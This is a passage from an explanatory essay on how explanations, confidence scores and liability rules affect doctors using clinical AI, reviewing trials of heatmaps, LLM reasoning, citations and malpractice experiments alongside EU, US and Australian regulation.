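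LIME can only weigh facts the system receives, so it could never list the birth of Alice's granddaughter. Bob would have to notice the omission himself.

For images such as X-rays, the most common explanation is a heatmap, which highlights the areas that most affect the AI's output. In the basic version, a computer works out how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. If f(x) is the output for image x, the map's brightness at pixel i is |∂f/∂xᵢ|.

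Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, point out that such a map shows where a network was sensitive but not what it detected there. A highlighted area over the heart could mean that the network detected an enlarged heart or a pacemaker. The map can also miss the decisive region. If the network is already almost certain, a slight change to that region may barely affect the output, so the map doesn't highlight it. Nicolson and colleagues also cite research showing that many heatmap methods produce maps that don't depend on the underlying model.

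### Heatmaps on biased models

The best-known trial of heatmaps tested whether they would expose models that researchers had deliberately biased. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of patients in acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. Participants had no AI for two cases and saw a model's predictions for six more, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The researchers randomly chose 226 participants to see heatmaps as well.

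The biased models' heatmaps highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team thought these faults were obvious and had expected participants to notice them.

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no AI (points) |
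|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points, and the heatmaps recovered only about 2 of those. Even that gain may be chance, since the range of uncertainty runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but it does rule out the heatmaps restoring all the lost accuracy. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients didn't have.

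### Later trials of image explanations

Later trials have mostly found that an AI's prediction helps doctors, but that explaining the prediction adds little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added, but the gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant.

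Nicolson and colleagues tried a more informative kind of explanation. Ten clinicians, nearly all sonographers, estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images with the help of a model. The explanations showed parts of earlier images that resembled parts of the new one, much as a sonographer might say that a fetus looks like a 30-week one she has seen before. The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days without the model, 15.7 with its estimates and 14.3 with the explanations too. The improvement from adding explanations was again not significant, and some participants did worse with them. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, such as their experience, predicted who would benefit.

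With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested a task the sonographers don't normally do by eye. The model alone was wrong by only 9.4 days, so most of them would have done better to copy it.

Some studies have found clear benefits, but several of them never tested bad advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases with correct advice. So did the X-ray experiment in which physicians were most accurate when the AI marked the image. Morton, in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, adds that the marks significantly helped internists and emergency physicians but not radiologists. These studies show that explanations can raise a, at least for people who find the task hard, but not how explanations affect b.

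### A false sense of understanding

The trials fit an argument that Babic, Gerke and colleagues made in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021). A doctor who reads a post-hoc explanation may feel that she understands why the system recommended a treatment, when she has seen only one of many explanations that would fit its outputs. They called this "ersatz understanding". They added that explanations can be unstable, so two nearly identical patients may get the same prediction for different stated reasons.

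If they are right, explanations should make doctors more confident without making them more accurate. Nicolson and colleagues did find that confidence rose with explanations, though only very slightly. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) compared 16 clinicians' work with and without an interpretable system, and found that the system raised their confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy. That comparison can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the predictions.

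The argument is weaker against interpretable models, and it doesn't rule out explanations for developers and auditors, who can use them to find faults before any patient is at risk. They are much better placed to do this than a doctor, who has only a few minutes to look at one patient's heatmap. A developer can examine a thousand heatmaps, notice that 300 of them highlight the same corner of the X-ray, and test whether the model relies on that corner by covering it and running the model again.

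This worked in 2021, when DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined networks that seemed good at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Using heatmaps and altered images, they found that the networks relied partly on text markers at the edge of the image and on the patient's position. These differed between the hospitals that had supplied the COVID and non-COVID images, and the networks did much worse on images from elsewhere. Similarly, a developer who saw Jabbour's heatmaps highlighting older patients' bones could have withdrawn the model.

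Explanations can mislead developers too. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which explanations failed to reveal that a model was relying on an irrelevant pattern. Explanations work best for checking a problem someone already suspects, so a hospital shouldn't take heatmaps that show no problem as proof that a model is sound.

### Inspecting a model's internal features

Researchers have recently begun to study the internal activity of medical models instead of imitating the models from outside. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent this activity as a combination of a few "features" at a time. Researchers work out what a feature stands for from the inputs that activate it. They can then turn it up or down to test whether it affects the model's output.

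In 2025, Bouzid and colleagues applied this to MAIRA-2, a model that writes chest X-ray reports. They found features for pacemakers, tubes, enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs. Adjusting these features changed the reports in the intended direction only some of the time.

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025), Ahsan and Wallace found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 models that responded to phrases such as "African American" but also to "incarceration". When they turned it up, the model rated patients as more likely to become belligerent. No doctor could have discovered this association from a single answer. But turning the feature down did little to reduce bias on realistic clinical tasks. The method is also, for now, a tool for developers that Bob couldn't use while Alice waits.

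### Written reasoning

Language models can explain their advice in sentences, which doctors find easier to follow than a list of weights. The strongest evidence that this helps comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7 points higher than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

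Part of that advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it didn't. The advantage persisted after adjusting for this difference. But the reasoning made no significant difference in the cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in every format.

The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch errors, but its figures don't support this very well. When the model was wrong, radiologists gave its wrong answer 30% of the time if they saw the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time if they saw a plain diagnosis. When the model was right but its explanation contained mistakes, they gave its answer 94% of the time with the reasoning and 81% without. So the reasoning seems mostly to have made radiologists more likely to accept good advice, even when it contained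 mistakes. The list of five diagnoses was clearly harmful when its first entry was wrong, because radiologists then gave that answer at least 63% of the time.

A more persuasive explanation can also make doctors more likely to accept bad advice. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a study from Seoul in which ten readers assessed 100 chest-imaging cases with a language model's help. Better-written rationales made readers more likely to accept the model's suggestions, whether they were right or wrong. In one case, the model mistook a tumour of the lung's lining for a different cancer but described the scan convincingly, and four of five readers accepted its answer. Readers with more expertise were somewhat less likely to be misled.

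Readers may also be wrong to assume that the written steps are the ones that produced the answer. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Walk the Talk?* They changed one fact at a time in medical exam questions, measured how much each change affected a model's answer, and compared the facts that mattered with those the model's explanation presented as important. In some cases these differed, so the explanation was misleading about the evidence behind the answer. More generally, written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how models work, because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps.

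Justifiable AI doesn't require faithful explanations, because an unfaithful explanation can still contain a good argument. But a doctor can't learn from an unfaithful explanation whether the model took account of her patient's kidney disease. To find that out, she would do better to change the input and see whether the recommendation changes, as Dr Parker could with PE-TER.

### Explanations a doctor can check

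Explanations seem most promising when they point the doctor to evidence she can assess herself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a dermatology assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians first answered questions alone. They then saw the assistant's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

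The assistant's citations were informative about whether its answer was right. It was right on 93% of questions where most of the physicians who checked thought a source supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. The table covers the 219 decisions in which either the physician's first answer or the assistant's was right, but not both.

| Physician's view of the sources | Accepted the assistant's correct answer | Gave up her own correct answer | Right in the end | Right if she had always followed |
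|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 101 of 144 | 121 of 144 |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 75 | 50 of 75 |

When a source seemed to support the answer, physicians' acceptance of correct advice (a) rose from 34% to 77%, but their acceptance of incorrect advice (b) rose from 8% to 65%. Chanda and colleagues emphasise the second change, since a physician who misreads a citation may abandon a correct diagnosis. The last column shows an equally large problem in the other direction. Even when no source seemed to support the answer, the assistant was right in two-thirds of these disagreements, and physicians rejected most of its good advice. They used the citations to judge the advice but gave them too much weight.

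The study didn't assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who had already decided the assistant was right may have read its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused all of these differences.

Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, measured checking more directly. They asked 56 medical students and doctors whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, and gave them advice that was wrong in a quarter of cases. Half the participants could open a card that gave no verdict but told them where to look and what to look for, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. When the advice was wrong, participants with the cards looked back and forth between the advice and the image more often, and spent longer on the image. Looking longer does not guarantee a correct answer,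 but it is a necessary step that highlighting part of the image may not prompt.

Extra detail doesn't help if the doctor can't tell what it implies about the advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. They followed its advice more when the two conclusions agreed, although the researchers had set the AI to be right 75% of the time in both cases. A doctor might be similarly reassured to learn that an AI reached the same conclusion from the scan and the blood tests. Before relying on that agreement, she should ask whether the system has been right more often when the two agree.

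Reviews of the wider literature report mixed results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 53 studies that examined explanations or displays of uncertainty. Understanding or accuracy improved in 38 of them, and 22 found that the format mattered, with some formats adding mental effort or encouraging overreliance. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025) found that the AI's correctness and clinicians' existing views of AI had more consistent effects than the presence of explanations.

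### Confidence scores, withheld advice and known failures

A direct estimate of how likely a system is to be wrong about this patient could help a doctor who disagrees with it. Suppose the system marks its advice as high-confidence in 13 of the 26 disagreements and is right in 12 of them, and marks it as low-confidence in the other 13 and is right in 6. If she follows the high-confidence advice and overrides the rest, she gets 91 patients in 100 right. This is only one more than if she always followed the system, because even its low-confidence advice is right nearly half the time.

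The confidence score also has to be reliable. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier medical research in which confidence scores improved diagnosis, but warns that modern neural networks often give wrong answers high confidence scores. In the Seoul study, decisions were better when the model's confidence was high. But in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians trusted high-confidence advice on breast ultrasound images so much that their accuracy fell, while low scores made them slower and more cautious. They all saw the different displays in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. In a very small study of blood-cell images, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts agreed with wrong predictions 40% of the time despite seeing uncertainty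 scores. Some of those predictions had low uncertainty scores, which would have encouraged the mistake.

Vague wording is a poor substitute for expressing uncertainty as a number. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged phrasing made people accept less advice without making them more accurate.

A system could instead withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and similar cases of respiratory failure. On the conditions that the model got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the model's prediction. When they instead saw a notice that the prediction had been withheld, they were right 55% of the time.

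When the AI withheld a prediction, clinicians also left more conditions untreated. They missed 42% of those that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI. They had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction wasn't evidence for or against the condition, but many apparently took it as a sign that the patient didn't have it. Clinicians who had used such tools before showed little of this effect, though they also differed in other ways. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so a real system would be less reliable at hiding wrong predictions.

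Doctors can sometimes improve on bad advice without any explanation. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical-care physicians difficult cases in which the AI's advice was often poor. Those who saw a single recommended treatment made an optimal choice 56% of the time, compared with the 32% they would have achieved by always following the recommendation. When it was poor, they often chose a similar but better treatment. Physicians who saw a list of options to avoid did worse, at 43%. Unaided physicians made an optimal choice 47% of the time, and no advice format differed significantly from that.

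Telling doctors where a system tends to fail may help more than telling them why it gave a particular answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research in which explanations that showed where and why an AI might fail improved people's decisions more than general accounts of its reasoning. In 2023 Cabrera, Perer and Hong gave people short descriptions of the kinds of case an AI handled badly, in tasks such as spotting fake reviews. The descriptions helped people both catch its mistakes and rely on it more where it was strong, which explanations have rarely done. Medical evidence is thinner, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that studies with targeted training on a system reported better diagnoses and more appropriate reliance, especially among novices.

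## Who answers for the decision

A doctor may be right to doubt a recommendation and still follow it because she could be sued for overriding it. McLaughlin and Spiess had to assume a penalty for going against advice, but other researchers have since tested how jurors might judge a doctor who disagreed with an AI system and was wrong.

### What mock jurors blame

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They presented hypothetical malpractice cases to more than 1,300 people acting as jurors, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The radiologist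 made the same mistake in every version of a case, but the versions differed in whether an AI had also read the scan, what it had found, and whether jurors learned its error rate.

| What jurors read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
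| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, error rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI flagged a problem that the radiologist had missed, jurors were much more likely to side against the radiologist than when there was no AI. When the AI had missed the problem too, they sided against the radiologist slightly less often than with no AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Telling jurors the AI's error rate cancelled the effect of the flag in the brain-bleed case but made little difference in the cancer case.

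Jurors have some reason to treat the flag as important, since a radiologist should have grounds for dismissing one. But they only hear about flags that turned out to be right. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and an AI flags 9 of them along with 50 normal scans. If a radiologist dismisses all 50 false alarms and one true flag, 50 of the 51 dismissals are correct, but the lawsuit will be about the missed bleed. Telling jurors the AI's error rate gives them some of that context.

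*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Bernstein worries radiologists will protect themselves by ordering follow-up scans, which cost money and make patients anxious. The verdicts alone might not change their decisions much. Suppose a radiologist considers a missed bleed 19 times as bad as a needless follow-up scan, so she orders one whenever the chance of a bleed is above 5%. Even if she minded a missed bleed only because she might lose in court, a rise in the risk of losing from 56.3% to 72.9% would increase the 19 to about 25 and lower her threshold to about 4%. But few disputes reach a jury. A record showing that the AI found the bleed could also make a lawyer more willing to take the case and an insurer more willing to settle, and the experiment didn't measure either effect.

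The team then tested whether the radiologist's own conduct mattered. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care after a single review of the scan, but only 53% thought so after two reviews that both missed the bleed.

Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author, said in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that such findings could help hospitals choose a workflow or decide whether to settle a case. Reading scans twice might help patients too, especially if the first reading came before the radiologist saw the AI's output. If the second look were a formality, it would improve only her legal defence. At two minutes each, second looks at 60 scans would also take two hours of her day.

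The participants read short written cases, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what makes a radiologist look careless than of how often radiologists would lose real trials.

### The pull towards standard care

The law can also encourage doctors to ignore an AI's advice. A doctor is usually negligent only if her care falls below the standard expected of a competent colleague. Price, Gerke and Cohen pointed out in 2019 that this makes an AI system legally safest for her to use when it confirms what she would have done anyway. If it recommends something unusual and she follows it, she may be liable for any harm. If she ignores it and gives standard care, she is probably safe even if the unusual treatment would have been better. Patients would then lose the benefit of the system when its advice was better than their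 doctors' judgment.

Jurors may be less attached to standard care than the legal rule suggests. In 2021 Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults cases in which an AI advised a doctor on a drug dose and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors more reasonable if they accepted the advice. But rejecting advice to give a nonstandard dose did not protect doctors in the same way. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care may itself come to include AI, in which case a doctor could be negligent for not consulting a system or for dismissing its output without a reason.

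Alice's case differs from these because neither treatment is a mistake in the way that missing a bleed is. Whether Bob chose well depends largely on what she wanted. As a patient, she needed him to tell her the likely effects of each treatment and let her choose between them. A record that he did so would probably also be his best legal protection.

### The clinician as safeguard

Regulators often rely on a doctor to catch an AI system's mistakes. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) argues that this arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and can't be relied on to protect patients. In its example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the tool's output, the patient may have unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she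 overrides it, she has to reassure the patient, document her decision and justify not doing a biopsy. She may also be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

According to the article, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. This assumes that a busy clinician can look after her patients while reliably detecting the errors of a system she can't inspect. The experiments on overriding suggest that she will catch only some of them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the clinician absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent.

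A clinician's review of the AI's recommendations makes patients safer if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Even then, she could be sued over errors she had no realistic chance of noticing. Her review can therefore be a worthwhile precaution and still be a poor reason to make her answer for the tool's errors.

### Why the doctor might still answer for it

The best argument for keeping the doctor responsible is that a patient needs someone who can explain the decision. Pozzi and colleagues connect accountability with being able to reconstruct the reasons for a treatment for the patient, which a doctor can't fully do if she has deferred to an opaque system. Responsibility also gives her a reason to check the output and ask about information the system lacks. If Bob could avoid all blame by citing the algorithm, he would have less reason to find out about Alice's granddaughter.

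Suing the developer may also be difficult. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are increasingly finding AI companies responsible for what their systems do, but that it is hard to prove fault inside an opaque model.

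European law is changing to make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by defective software. A revised product liability directive, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It also lets a court presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

These arguments mix two kinds of responsibility. Answering to the patient means explaining and defending a decision, while liability means paying for the harm. Bob can owe Alice an honest account of why he recommended palliative care even if the developer would have to pay for a fault in its software. Second opinions can spread the duty to answer to the patient among doctors, but they don't increase the developer's share of liability.

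One way to divide liability is to assign each part to whoever could most easily have prevented the harm. A doctor can ask what her patient wants and notice when a recommendation contradicts the notes. A hospital can test a system on its own patients before requiring doctors to use it. Only the developer can disclose how the system was trained and find a fault that appears once in a thousand cases. Jurors don't seem to divide blame this way. According to Bettelheim, Johns Hopkins researchers found that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

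### What American doctors are asking for

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, proposes a similar division in a framework it published in autumn 2026. The AMA says the framework is meant to clarify accountability, protect patients and support responsible innovation. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, the framework splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It also targets indemnification clauses, which make a vendor's customer cover the vendor's legal losses.

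In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that it also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA thinks a hospital, insurer or other organisation that requires doctors to use a particular product should be responsible for harmful errors that result. One of its examples is a system that bases a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the physician may have no way to check those inputs.

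The example is persuasive, but the AMA represents doctors, who would benefit from the shield. Other groups also want someone else to take responsibility. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how systems perform. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid extra monitoring that isn't based on a product's risk.

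The AMA also wants doctors to stay in charge, and in June it adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool under physician oversight. These policies are consistent with the liability proposal if doctors answer for their own judgement and developers answer for hidden faults in the product. It would be harder to defend giving doctors the final say but no liability for using it badly.

If the law protected doctors who followed a system but not those who reasonably overrode it, their safest course would be to defer every time. Bob could be liable if he listened to Alice and recommended chemotherapy, but not if he used the algorithm as intended and gave her palliative care. A better law would protect any reasonable decision to follow or override the system, and would not count following it as reasonable if the doctor had never asked what the patient wanted.

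### What regulators require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that human overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. An opaque system can meet these conditions, because a doctor can reject a recommendation without knowing what produced it.

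The requirement isn't in force yet. An amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The Act also requires makers to tell users how accurate a high-risk system is. They must record what they designed it to optimise, but this goes in technical documentation meant for regulators. A doctor could therefore know the error rate of an algorithm like Bob's without knowing that its makers had trained it to maximise QALYs.

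US law gives more weight to reasons. Since 2016, it has exempted some decision-support software from the FDA's medical-device rules if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify. The FDA's January 2026 guidance was more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation, but it kept the independent-review test. Makers can help doctors with this review by describing the software's logic, the data behind it and the test results in plain language.

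An opaque system that fails the test is still legal, but it becomes a medical device, and the FDA can then require evidence that it is safe and effective. Either the doctor must be able to check the recommendation or the regulator checks the product. The first option depends on how well the doctor reviews the recommendation, and the law doesn't require her to review it at all. The regulator's oversight also has gaps. The Minnesota Medical Association's *AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) points out that no national policy governs AI that falls outside the device rules, even though some of it has clinical uses. The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework.

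Australia appears to be the strictest of the three, given the ban on black-box AI in healthcare that Prince and Savulescu object to. Such a ban would exclude an opaque system even if it had outperformed doctors in every trial. Australian rules have also distinguished between advice and deference: in 2021 the government exempted some decision-support software from registration, provided its makers didn't intend it to replace a health professional's judgement.

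| Rule | Accuracy | Reasons | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14 | Covered elsewhere in the Act | Enough to interpret the output | Makers record it for regulators |
| US, independent-review test | Mainly a matter for software that fails the test | Required for the exemption | No separate requirement |
| Australia's ban, as Prince and Savulescu describe it | Not sufficient | Required | Not part of the ban |

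None of these rules clearly entitles a doctor to know what a system was trained to optimise, although she may have to answer for a recommendation that depends on it. This would be easy to fix in the EU, where makers already have to describe the objective in writing for regulators and could include the same description in their instructions for doctors.
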